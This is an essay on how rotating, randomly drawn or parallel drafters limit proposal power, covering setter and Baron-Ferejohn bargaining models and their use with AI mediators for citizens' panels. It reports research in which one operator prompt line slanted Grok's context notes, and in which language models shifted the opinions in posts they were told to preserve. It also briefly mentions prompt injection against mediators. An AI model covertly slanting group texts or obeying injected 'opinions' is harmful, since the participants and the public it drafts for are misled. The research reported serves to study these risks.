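# Rotating, randomly drawn and multiple independent drafters as limits on proposal power

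## What a drafter gains, and three ways to share the drafting

Proposal power is the advantage a drafter has over an ordinary voter from choosing the text that others vote on. It arises wherever one party writes the text and the rest can only accept or reject it, as when a school board puts a budget to a referendum or a committee sends a bill to the floor under a rule that forbids amendments. Somebody has to write the text, so a group cannot abolish the drafter's job, but it can share it by having drafters take turns, choosing one at random, or asking several to write at once. In recent experiments some of the drafters are AI systems.

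A few terms recur in all of these settings. The group accepts or rejects a draft in the *ratification vote*, and the *quota* is the number of votes the draft needs to pass. The *reversion* is what happens if no draft passes. For example, last year's budget continues or the old treaty stays in force. *Recognition* is the right to write the next draft, a term from parliamentary practice, where members may move a motion only after the chair recognises them. A *recognition rule* determines who drafts next, whether by lottery, fixed rota or the chair's choice.

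### One draft against the reversion

Suppose a panel of citizens must decide how much of a city centre to close to cars. Every answer is a point on a line from 0 (close nothing) to 1 (close everything). Each member has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. Cars are already banned from a tenth of the streets, so the reversion, which is the outcome if the panel adopts nothing, is 0.1. The median member, with half of the others on either side, wants 0.5. The member who writes the draft wants 0.8. A draft passes with a simple majority.

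If the panel could vote on any pair of options, 0.5 would beat every other point on the line, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But the panel votes only on one draft, against the reversion at 0.1. That reversion is 0.4 below the median member's favourite, so she prefers any draft between 0.1 and 0.9. The drafter proposes his own favourite, 0.8, and she votes for it along with everyone who wants more closure than she does, which makes a majority. The members who vote yes are better off than under the reversion, but the drafter gets exactly what he wanted and the median member ends up 0.3 from her favourite.

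Political scientists call this the setter model. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built it for American localities where a board or bureau proposes a budget and residents approve or defeat it. Their "agenda setter" wants the largest budget that can pass, and on the line above would propose 0.9. A setter whose favourite point falls short of that limit would propose the favourite instead.

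How much the drafter gains depends on how bad the reversion is. If the reversion *r* lies below the median *m* and the drafter's favourite *d* lies above *m*, the result is the smaller of *d* and 2*m* − *r*.

| Reversion | Limit of what the median member accepts | Result with the drafter at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

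Romer and Rosenthal illustrated the point with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve, and if the old one is bad enough, they will approve one that costs more than any of them would like. They also suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain sum without asking the voters. That sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and for many districts it was zero. If the model is right, those districts will spend more today, other things equal, because their voters must choose between the board's budget and no budget. If proposals really competed, spending in 1916 should make no difference.

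A higher quota also limits the drafter. If the draft needs so many votes that a member at 0.3 has to agree, the limit falls from 0.9 to 0.5, because the reversion is only 0.2 from that member's favourite. But a higher quota makes deadlock more likely, and if a member at 0.1 has to agree, nothing can pass.

The model assumes one issue, one vote, full turnout, no deals among voters, and a drafter who knows what everybody wants. Rosenthal himself called this structure enormously restrictive in *The Setter Model* (1990). Relaxing these assumptions does not always help the voters. Lupia (1992) gave conditions under which any uncertainty among voters leaves them with only two possible outcomes, the reversion and the setter's favourite, neither of which need be near the median. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) showed that, on questions with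 several dimensions, a single drafter who can make many proposals in succession may do better still.

Romer and Rosenthal closed by asking, but not answering, whether some competition for the setter's position would move the result to the median or leave part of the monopoly power intact. Rotation, lotteries and parallel drafts all open that position to others.

### AI mediators and their operators

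An AI mediator reads participants' opinions and drafts a statement for the group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then writes a number of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the candidates. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election under the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time, and shows the group the winner or the top few. The members criticise the statement, the system redrafts it in response, and the members vote on the new versions. In trials, participants preferred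 the system's statements to those of human mediators, and one question took about fifteen minutes.

The *operator* is the person or body that chooses, instructs and runs the mediator. When the mediator's statement goes to a ratification vote, the operator is in much the same position as a panel member who drafts the text, and can steer it at several points.

Instructions are the most direct of these. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, audited a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to users' posts. They ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half of the time. X's prompt contained four guidelines, which the researchers removed one by one. Without the one that asked for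 "challenging mainstream narratives", the slant was no longer statistically significant. The audit shows that one line of instructions can move the output in a direction that readers can't easily notice, although explaining a post is a different task from drafting for a group.

The operator also picks the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models improve people's posts on contested topics, with explicit instructions to preserve the meaning, and all of them shifted the opinions expressed, mostly in the same directions. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted how it shifted other people's. For example, the models expressed a favourable view of atheism but edited posts against it. Asking a mediator for its opinions is therefore a weak check on what it will do to a draft. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scored 18 models as summarisers of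 public opinions, and their average scores were fairly close, ranging from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the models, the summaries represented minority opinions less well than others.

A less visible choice is the rule for picking one draft from several candidates. Suppose five members' favourite positions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and the candidates are 0.5 and 0.6. Majority rule picks 0.5. A rule that minimizes the largest distance between the draft and any member's favourite picks 0.6, because 0.5 leaves the member at 1.0 further from her favourite than 0.6 leaves anyone. Both rules are defensible, and a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried versions of the second, but the operator who sets the rule chooses between the two results before anyone votes. The result also depends on which candidates are written. According to Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine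 did nothing to make its candidates diverse except check that no two were identical, so a compromise that the first model never wrote could not win.

Participants can also manipulate a mediator, by submitting an "opinion" that is really a set of instructions to the system. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated this attack, known as prompt injection, in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from a British deliberation experiment. Sharing the drafting among operators addresses the operator's power, but any protection it gives against prompt injection is incidental.

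### Turns, lots and parallel drafts

Such drafting could happen on the scale of a citizens' panel. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* (2026), about 150 people, selected at random from all 27 member states, worked for three months and finished with 23 recommendations. In a hypothetical panel like this one, three AI mediators turn the members' opinions into draft recommendations. A university, the city government and a federation of local associations each run one mediator.

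*Rotation* means drafting turns that follow an order known in advance. For example, the programme members receive before the first session might assign transport to the university's mediator, housing to the city's and parks to the federation's. *Random recognition* means drawing each drafter by lot just before the draft is written. After the panel discusses transport, the chair draws one of three operators' names from a bowl, and that operator's mediator receives the opinions, so nobody knows whom to lobby until the draw. *Parallel drafting* means that several drafters write separate versions of the same text at the same time. All three mediators receive the same opinions on transport, none sees the others' work, and the panel ranks the three drafts before holding a ratification vote on the winner.

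*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a working public platform that comes close to parallel drafting. AI agents deliberate on it for absent users, and any agent can add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent ranks the whole pool, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Unlike mediators that draft for everybody, these agents represent individual users. The platform's operator still has some influence, because the platform places each new statement in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent ranks it properly, and this default affects how quickly a late draft can win.

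Equal chances to draft do not by themselves make any single draft fair. Suppose the three operators' favourites on the line are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with the median still at 0.5 and the reversion at 0.1. All three favourites can pass against that reversion. If a fair lottery picks one operator and the panel votes once, the result averages 0.5, but the actual text is at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Two times out of three it lies 0.3 from the median, as far as under the permanent drafter. Rotation has the same defect in any one session, and it evens out over time only if the topics matter about equally.

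If rejection leads to another draw instead of straight to the reversion, members compare a draft with their *continuation value*, which is what they expect to get if bargaining continues. This usually gives them more to hold out for, but in the standard model, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, the randomly drawn drafter still takes far more than an equal share.

Parallel drafting can do better within a single decision. A majority offered 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 side by side picks 0.5, but this depends on someone drafting 0.5. If the operators want 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and write what they want, the panel picks 0.7 and the median member is hardly better off than before. Models from different companies have been found to lean the same way on many topics, so three operators with separate offices may still produce three drafts with the same slant. Parallel drafting also shifts some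 power to whoever chooses among the drafts, so if the chair chooses instead of the members, the chair becomes the setter.

### Yardsticks

Proposal power looks different before and after the drafter is drawn. *Before the draw* means each member's expected result while nobody knows who will draft, and *after the draw* means the actual result once the drafter is known. For the panel on the line, the table gives the distance between the result and a member's own favourite, so a smaller number is better for that member.

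| Member's favourite | Permanent drafter at 0.8 | Fair lottery, before the draw | Fair lottery, after the draw falls on 0.8 | Text always at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Before the draw, the lottery removes the advantage that the member at 0.8 had over the member at 0.2. After the draw, the figures are the same as under the permanent drafter. The last column shows that, compared with a text that always sits at the median, the lottery gives the two outer members no gain on average and leaves the median member 0.2 worse off.

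*Distance from the median* measures how far a text has moved from what a majority would have chosen among all the options. It must be calculated for each draft separately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, as in the lottery. It is also of limited use when a recommendation covers several matters at once, as real ones do, because there may then be no option that beats all the others. This can happen even with a single budget. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, majority preferences run in a circle for some conditions of the old bridge, so every option loses to some other.

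That circle is also a reason to count *time to agreement*. Romer and Rosenthal credited the single-setter arrangement with always producing a decision and keeping the effort of deciding low. Theorists usually count time in rounds of proposals, but a panel counts it in hours and pages to read. An AI mediator can write a draft in seconds, so most of the extra work in parallel drafting falls on the members, who have to compare three texts instead of reading one.

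*Consistency of the text* means that a term keeps its meaning from one clause to the next and that no recommendation undoes another. A permanent drafter has an obvious advantage here, but this criterion has been measured the least. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* rated summaries for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and fitness for policy use, none of which directly measures contradiction. Low and colleagues came closer. They compared ten ways of producing one statement from many opinions and found that no method ranked first both on how well agents recognised their own views in the statement and on whether a policymaker could draft from it. However, the comparison covered only ten deliberations and used language models as judges, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the ratings of general-purpose models never correlated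 with human ratings above 0.4.

Participants' satisfaction with the process is easier to measure than any of this, but it can be misleading. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), participants worked in groups to allocate money to charities. They consistently preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, although the facilitator did not significantly increase their agreement.

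## Theory of a randomly drawn drafter

When a group draws its drafter by lot, and draws again after every rejection, a member who votes no may write the next draft. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, worked out how much that chance is worth in a model of a parliament dividing public money among its members' districts.

### Dividing a sum

An odd number of members, *n*, must divide a fixed sum of 1. Each member cares only about their own share. At the start of each round, the group draws one member at random, with equal probability. That member proposes a division, and the group votes on it immediately by simple majority. Nobody may amend the proposal, a restriction theorists call the closed rule. If the proposal passes, the game ends. If it fails, nobody receives anything in that round, and the next round starts with a new draw, in which the same member may be drawn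 again.

A share received one round later is worth δ times as much as the same share now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a share loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. A group with δ close to 1 is patient, either because its members don't mind waiting or because the rounds are short.

The course notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) solve the game first for two rounds, working backwards. In the second round the drafter can keep everything, since the others get nothing by refusing. Before the second draw, then, each member has one chance in *n* of getting the whole sum, which is an expected share of 1/*n*. Seen from the first round this is worth δ/*n*, and that is the price of a vote. The first drafter needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides his own. He offers δ/*n* to that many members, nothing to the rest, and keeps

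1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

The result is the same without a last round if members' behaviour is stationary, meaning that they respond only to the current draft and not to earlier events. Every round then looks like the first, all members have equal prospects before the draw, and the first draft passes, so each again expects 1/*n*. The drafter has no reason to depart from the plan, because a lower offer would lose votes he needs, buying a sixth vote in a group of nine would gain him nothing, and a failed draft would leave him with only δ/*n*. He also picks his partners at random. If drafters were known to favour certain members, those members could expect more from the next round and would demand more for their votes, so drafters would turn to members who would accept less. Eraslan proved in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model* that stationary behaviour allows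 no other set of expected shares.

With three members and δ = 1, the drafter keeps 2/3 and gives 1/3 to one of the others. With nine members, he keeps 5/9 and gives 1/9 to each of four others. If δ is 0.8, his share rises to 0.73 in the group of three and 0.64 in the group of nine, because impatient members accept less in return for their votes. In a very large group of patient members, his share approaches one half.

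So the drafter's share falls as the group grows, but his advantage over each other member increases. In the patient group of nine, once the drafter has been drawn, each other member has an even chance of being one of his four partners and so expects 1/18. The drafter gets ten times that. In the group of three he gets four times what each other member expects, and in general the ratio is *n* + 1.

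Stationary behaviour is a strong assumption. Without it, according to the notes, any division can be an equilibrium once there are at least five members and δ exceeds (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1)), which is about 0.69 for nine members. For example, the group might expect equal shares, vote down any drafter who asks for more, and let the next drafter give that drafter nothing. The same kind of threat could sustain a division in which one member gets everything. These threats work only if everyone remembers who deviated and how to punish them, which is difficult for members who have just met. Such norms are more plausible in a long-standing committee, so the formula is a weaker guide there.

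### Compared with a permanent drafter

*Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Duggan and Ma, 2017) analyses a game in which the same person drafts in every round. If the members have nothing until they agree, and delay is costly, the drafter keeps the whole sum. A voter who refuses can only hope to be paid under a later draft by the same person. If she expects *v* from the next round, her vote now costs δ*v*, where the discount factor δ is less than one. In a group of nine, she has an even chance of being one of the four whose votes the drafter buys, so *v* must equal half of δ*v*, which is possible only if *v* is zero.

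In the group of nine, the permanent drafter's share exceeds an equal share by 8/9 of the total, and the drawn drafter's exceeds it by 4/9 when δ = 1. The lottery therefore removes half of the excess. In a group of any size it removes the fraction δ/2, so it removes less when members are less patient. If δ is 0, members care only about the present round. The lottery then removes nothing after the draw, and the drawn drafter takes everything, just as the permanent one does.

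Unless the members are very patient, the gap between the two drafters is narrower when members already receive equal shares during the talks, for instance under last year's budget. Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, extended the random-draw game to cases of this kind. The table applies their results, and those of Duggan and Ma, to nine members deciding by simple majority. In the last two columns, the members keep receiving equal shares of the sum until a draft passes.

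| δ | Drawn drafter, nothing until agreement | Permanent drafter, nothing until agreement | Drawn drafter, equal shares until agreement | Permanent drafter, equal shares until agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| close to 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | close to 1 |

An equal reversion protects voters against a randomly drawn drafter however patient they are, although he still takes five times an equal share. It protects only impatient voters against a permanent drafter. A member who refuses a permanent drafter's offer keeps her one-ninth share only until his next draft passes, and that draft may leave her out. The more weight she gives to later rounds, the more this risk matters to her and the less she will accept now, so patience strengthens a permanent drafter even though it weakens a drawn one.

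### Before and after the draw

Before the draw the lottery is fair, since every member expects 1/*n* of the sum. After it, in a patient group of nine, the drafter gets 5/9, four members get 1/9 each and four get nothing, so each member enters the draw with a 4/9 chance of getting nothing.

Repeated decisions even this out slowly. If the group makes three separate decisions of equal size, on average about 9% of members get nothing from any of them. After nine decisions, each member still has about a one in three chance of never having drafted. In the model, members are indifferent to risk, so they value a one-in-nine chance of the whole sum as much as a certain ninth. People who would rather have the certain ninth are worse off under the lottery even before the draw.

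### Higher quotas

If a draft needs *q* votes, including the drafter's own, he has to buy *q* − 1 of them and keeps

1 − δ(*q* − 1)/*n*.

This follows from a more general model in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2017) when every member has the same sum to distribute. For nine members who have nothing until they agree, the drafter's share is as follows.

| Votes needed | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
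|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Under unanimity the drafter must offer everyone a share large enough to win their vote, and in a fully patient group all shares are equal. At δ = 0.9 he still gets twice as much as anybody else, and at δ = 0.5 unanimity limits his share no more than a simple majority does in a patient group. Patience and the quota together constrain him, because a high quota means he needs more votes and patience raises the share he must offer for each.

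According to *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014), the first drafter can get everything if members know the order of drafters in advance and a proposal can pass without unanimity. When unanimity is required, patient members get close to equal shares even if they know the order.

Eraslan and Merlo studied an exception, in which the amount to be shared depends on who drafts, for instance because some members are better at formulating and carrying out proposals. Suppose three members must decide unanimously, and a draft by either of the first two creates a sum of 1 while a draft by the third creates 2. If δ is above 3/4, the third member will turn down anything the others can offer, because waiting for her own turn is worth more than 1 to her. When her turn comes she keeps the full 2, since the others can get nothing by holding out. The other two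 therefore gain nothing from having an equal chance of being drawn. This cannot happen under majority rule, because a weaker drafter can pass a proposal without the third member's vote, and some other member always expects a positive share.

Even without such differences, unanimity slows agreement. In Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, groups of three divided money in the laboratory, and unanimity led to more equal shares but also to more rejections and more costly delay.

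### Positions on a line

When a group divides something among its members, each can get a different share. But when it has to settle on a single position, such as how much of a city centre to close to cars, everybody gets the same result, so a drafter can't win one member's vote by taking from another. He can only move the text towards the members whose votes he needs.

Banks and Duggan solved this case for members whose loss grows with the square of their distance from the adopted text. The reversion *r* stays in force while bargaining continues. With these losses a draft passes exactly when the median member accepts it, so what matters is how far from her favourite, *m*, she is willing to go. Call that distance *D*. If she accepts, she loses *D*². If she refuses, she spends a round under the reversion and then faces a new draw. With probability 1/*n* she drafts herself and loses nothing.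 Otherwise, if the other members' favourites all lie beyond her limit, the drafter goes exactly to that limit and she loses *D*² again. She is indifferent when

*D*² = (1 − δ)(*m* − *r*)² + δ((*n* − 1)/*n*)*D*².

As δ approaches 1, the first term on the right disappears, and the equation can hold only if *D* goes to zero. The median member is then willing to refuse a draft far from her favourite because the next one may be exactly what she wants, so drafters who know this have to propose something closer. Their distance from the median also depends on the reversion, and a reversion near the median keeps their drafts near it however impatient the group is.

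The calculation also works for drafters who have no vote, as long as one of them has the same favourite as the median member. The three operators are again at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with the median member at 0.5 and the reversion at 0.1. If a rejection leads to a new draw, the drafts move as follows.

| δ | Draft if 0.2 is drawn | Draft if 0.5 is drawn | Draft if 0.8 is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
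| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The average is 0.5 in every row, so the lottery looks equally balanced before the draw at any level of patience, but patience makes a large difference once a drafter is drawn. A permanent drafter at 0.8 would get 0.8 in all five rows. Banks and Duggan found, as did Duggan and Ma, that on a line a fixed drafter gets the same result with endless rounds as with a single vote, because rejecting his proposal only leads him to make it again.

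The prospect of a central draft moves the other drafters' proposals toward the middle, but the lottery can't supply one if nobody in it wants to write one. If the operators are instead at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the same reasoning at δ = 0.9 gives drafts of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.76. As patience grows, all three drafts settle at 0.7, the position of the most moderate operator, just as under parallel drafting. In an operator lottery, then, having an operator near the middle of the panel matters more than the number of operators.

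In the division game, patient members could sustain any result if they remembered the past. This may not hold when drafts lie on a line. Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, dropped the assumption of stationary behaviour and still found that every draft that can pass moves to the median's favourite as members become patient. Their argument starts from the two most extreme drafts that could pass, one on each side of the median. A majority likes one of these at least as well as the other. For that other draft to pass, somebody in this majority must prefer it to another round. But this member has some chance of being drawn next and could then propose the median's favourite. That proposal would either pass or leave her about as well off as if it had. If she is patient, she does better to wait, so the extreme draft could not have passed.

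The proof allows the chances of being drawn to change from round to round, even in response to earlier proposals, as long as nobody's chance falls towards zero. It therefore does not cover a strict rota. It also assumes that members vote one after another and see each other's votes. *A folk theorem for the one-dimensional spatial bargaining model* (2015) proves that when votes are public but simultaneous, patient members can again sustain arbitrary positions. In theory, then, a panel that votes by roll call has a stronger guarantee than one that votes by a show of hands.

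With two issues, the pull to the centre is even weaker. Banks and Duggan describe five members, one whose favourite point is the centre of a square and four whose favourites are its corners. The centre is the reversion and would beat any other point in a majority vote. But if members dislike large distances strongly enough and δ is at least 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which each member proposes his or her own favourite and it passes. The members at the two neighbouring corners vote for a proposed corner because the next draw might produce the corner opposite their own, which they fear more. There is also a second equilibrium in which everybody proposes the centre, and the rules do not determine which equilibrium the group will reach.

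### Which model fits a group statement

A statement by a citizens' panel has features of both games. Its overall stance, such as closing half of the city centre to cars, is a position on a line, and everyone who signs gets the same stance. If the panel can easily reject a draft and draw another drafter, the theory predicts a result near the median whoever is drawn.

Choosing which points to include, and how much space to give each, is closer to dividing a sum, because a paragraph on disabled parking leaves less room for delivery vans. The theory's prediction is much less reassuring here. A drafter who needs five votes out of nine could give more than half of the page to his own concerns, include one point each for four others, and leave out the other four members. Over many statements, the lottery would share this advantage fairly, but the space within each statement would still be divided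 very unequally.

Drafting a text is only partly like dividing money. Two members may share a concern, so one sentence can serve both, and readers may value a short text, so each added point makes it slightly worse for everyone. Both differences make including members less of a sacrifice for the drafter than in the division game, or at least change which members are worth including. An outside operator may also have no points of its own to insert and care only about the stance.

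A drafter can also trade stance against emphasis. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman 2007) models a legislature that splits one budget between projects for single districts and goods that benefit everybody. In this model, a proposer can exploit partners who care strongly about the collective goods by providing less of them and directing more private benefits to himself. By analogy, members who care mostly about the overall recommendation may be the easiest for a drafter to win over, because they will vote for a text with an acceptable stance even if it gives most of the space to the drafter's concerns. A panel that checks only whether the stance is near the median would miss this.

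### Delay under the closed rule

Both games predict that the first draft passes, whichever member is drawn. The drafter knows what each member would accept, and a failed round wastes value, so he can offer the members whose votes he needs what they would get by waiting and keep the value that delay would have wasted. Although no delay occurs, the loss it would cause still shapes the result because it determines how much the drafter must offer for each vote.

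Banks and Duggan examined when agreement can be delayed if members may like the reversion. When policies lie on a line and the group uses majority rule, delay can occur only if the reversion is already the median member's favourite. Delay then changes nothing, because the group would adopt that policy anyway. Under unanimity, the reversion remains in force for good if no other policy would make every member better off. On a line, this covers every reversion between the two outermost members' favourites, so a panel that requires unanimity to change an existing policy will often be unable to change it, however it chooses its drafters. When the alternative to agreement was nothing, unanimity instead led a patient group to equal shares.

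Real drafters don't know exactly what the others would accept, which makes rejections more likely. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) studied bargaining in which each member has private information about what she would accept. Under unanimity, a member has a reason to refuse an early offer, because refusing suggests that she will accept only a larger share, and the next drafter still needs her vote. Under majority rule, the same refusal can get her excluded from the next coalition. For a wide range of cases, agreement in the first period is therefore more likely under majority rule, even apart from the fact that it requires fewer votes.

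The prediction that bargaining ends in a single round also depends on the closed rule, which bans amendments. In Britz and Gersbach's *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (2026), a second member, also drawn by lot, may either endorse the first draft, which sends it to a vote, or replace it with another. The first drafter doesn't know who will be drawn, and he would have to concede a lot to make the text attractive to everybody. He usually satisfies only some of the others and risks the draw picking someone else, so the text may go through several versions before someone endorses it. The delays grow with the size of the group and can do so much harm that, before the draw, every member would have been better off under the closed rule. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee bargain with amendments and then putting its text to the whole body for a yes-or-no vote.

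They attribute the cost of delay to drafting, since a vote is quick but a new proposal has to be legally sound and fit with existing law. One of their examples is German coalition agreements, which have taken between one and six months since 1990. An AI mediator removes most of the writing time, so δ for a panel that uses one would depend mainly on how many drafts its members are willing to read and vote on. If members will consider several, each drawn drafter has to offer more for a vote and stay closer to the median, even though in equilibrium the first draft still passes. If members are tired and want to finish, δ is low, and a randomly drawn operator has nearly as much freedom as a permanent one.

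## Theory of known turns, weighted draws and competition to draft

A randomly drawn drafter has to offer members something for their votes because anyone who refuses might write the next draft. If the group announces the order of turns in advance, most members know they won't write the next one, so they will accept less for their votes.

### Three announced turns

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must divide a sum of 1, and two votes pass a draft. Alice drafts first, then Bob if her draft fails, then Carol if his fails. If Carol's draft fails too, nobody gets anything.

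The result follows from working backwards. On the last turn, Carol needs one vote besides her own, and the others gain nothing by refusing, so she keeps everything. On the second turn, Alice knows that Carol will take everything if Bob's draft fails, so she will vote for it in return for next to nothing, and Bob keeps the whole sum. On the first turn, Alice also needs one vote. Bob would demand a lot for his, because he would take everything on his own turn. Carol would accept nothing, because Bob's draft would pass with Alice's vote before her own turn arrived. Alice therefore wins Carol's vote and keeps everything.

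If a draft needs all three votes, nobody can pass anything without Carol, who has the last turn. At δ = 0.9 she gets 0.81, Alice 0.10 and Bob 0.09. If the turns rotate forever, the shares under unanimity are much closer together: Ali and colleagues' formula gives Alice 0.37, Bob 0.33 and Carol 0.30. Under majority rule, endless rotation still gives Alice everything.

### How many successors members must rule out

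Ali and colleagues proved a general theorem that does not require a complete rota. As before, *n* is the number of members and *q* the number of votes a draft needs, but *q* must now be smaller than *n*. If members can always rule out at least *q* members as the next drafter one round ahead, the first drafter takes the whole sum. Under simple majority *q* is (*n* + 1)/2, so a group of nine must be able to rule out five, leaving up to four possible successors. The result also holds if they can rule out *q* − 1 members other than the current drafter.

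When the talks have a last round, this holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that members act in their own interest at every point, even those the group never reaches. Without a last round, it holds in every stationary equilibrium, where "stationary" still allows members to respond to the date, past drafters and what they know about coming drafters. The model also assumes the closed rule, votes cast in a fixed order, a reversion of zero and a δ below 1.

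The proof shows that if the first drafter had to pay anyone, later offers would have to grow until one exceeded the whole sum. Suppose the first drafter's most expensive partner costs a tenth of the sum. The *n* − *q* members he leaves out must cost at least as much, or he would have chosen them, so at least *n* − *q* + 1 members cost a tenth or more. Since the group has ruled out *q* members as the next drafter, at least one person belongs to both sets. She cannot draft next, so she must expect an offer from whoever does, and because it comes a round later, it must be at least 0.1/δ. The same reasoning applies to that drafter's partners, and so on. With δ = 0.9, somebody would have to offer more than the whole sum after 22 rounds. The same argument rules out any other positive payment, so the first drafter pays nothing.

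Below the threshold, the drafter's share rises with each member the group can rule out as the next drafter. The table applies the formula to nine very patient members who decide by simple majority, when each member not ruled out is equally likely to draft next.

| Members ruled out one round ahead | First drafter's average share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
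| 5 or more | 1 |

Ordinary procedures can easily reach the threshold. In many parliamentary systems, parties take turns trying to form a government. If no party has a majority of the seats, knowing which party comes next always rules out enough members to reach the threshold under simple majority rule. A chair who picks the drafters can have the same effect if members know one round ahead who will chair and which few allies that person favours.

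Near-certainty supports the result less strongly when members are patient. Suppose the group knows only that each of five members has at most a 1% chance of drafting next. At δ = 0.9, the bound derived by Ali and colleagues allows each partner up to 0.083, so it guarantees the drafter only 0.67, compared with 0.60 under a fully random draw. At δ = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.01 per partner. Partners may get less than these bounds.

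A member's reversion share is what they receive if every draft fails, and a higher share does not necessarily help them. With at least seven members, three rounds and a known next drafter, very patient members may end up with nothing even if all their reversion shares are positive. The proof requires that these shares all differ and that no bare majority's shares add up to the whole sum. Members with high reversion shares would demand more for their votes near the end, so drafters leave them out. Earlier drafters can then win their votes without offering them anything.

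Allowing amendments helps other members more, but only those who may make them. If one known member can either endorse the draft or amend it freely, a patient drafter splits the sum about equally with that member and gives the rest nothing. If every other member must endorse the draft in turn, shares become nearly equal. But if amendments must stay close to the original draft, the first drafter can again get almost everything.

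Announcing the next drafter also lowers the satisfaction that risk-averse members can expect before anyone knows who will draft. Ali and colleagues give an example with three patient members whose satisfaction is the square root of their share. Each member's expected satisfaction is 0.45 if the draw comes late and 0.33 if the group always knows the next drafter. A guaranteed third of the sum would give each member 0.58.

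### Publishing the order

A published rota can concentrate power that a late draw would spread, even though the rota looks fairer because everyone can see that their turn will come. Ali and colleagues point out that a group can make its drafters less predictable either by choosing them at random or by keeping its procedures obscure, and that obscurity invites corruption. A public draw held just before each draft keeps the drafter unpredictable without the corruption that obscure procedures invite.

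The panel only has to leave undecided who will draft after a rejection. It can safely announce that the university's mediator will draft first in the session on transport, as long as a rejection leads to a new draw. If the task instead passes automatically to the city's mediator, the members know the next drafter in advance and the theorem applies.

Even a late draw makes voters demand more for their votes only if they might be drawn themselves. When outside operators draft and panel members vote, everyone knows that no voter will write the next draft. A more general version of the theorem covers this case. In the model, if the operators want space in the text for their own concerns, the first to draft can take all of it, however late the draw. The panel could avoid this by drawing one of its own members, who would then instruct a mediator.

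The danger of known turns lies mainly in decisions about how to divide something. When the choice is a point on a single line, known turns can even help. In the earlier example, the three operators are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the median member is at 0.5, the reversion is at 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Under a late draw, the outer operators draft 0.30 and 0.70. If the operators instead take turns in the repeating order 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, the same calculation gives drafts of 0.63, 0.50 and 0.33. The operator at 0.8 has to draft closer to 0.5 because the median member knows that the next operator will propose her preferred outcome. This protection weakens in a longer rota, where the central operator's turn may be many rounds away.

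### No second turn until everyone has had one

Kim (2019), in *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, analysed a rule that falls between a rota and a fresh draw each round. Under this rule, the group draws each drafter from those who have not yet had a turn, and once all have drafted, everyone goes back into the draw.

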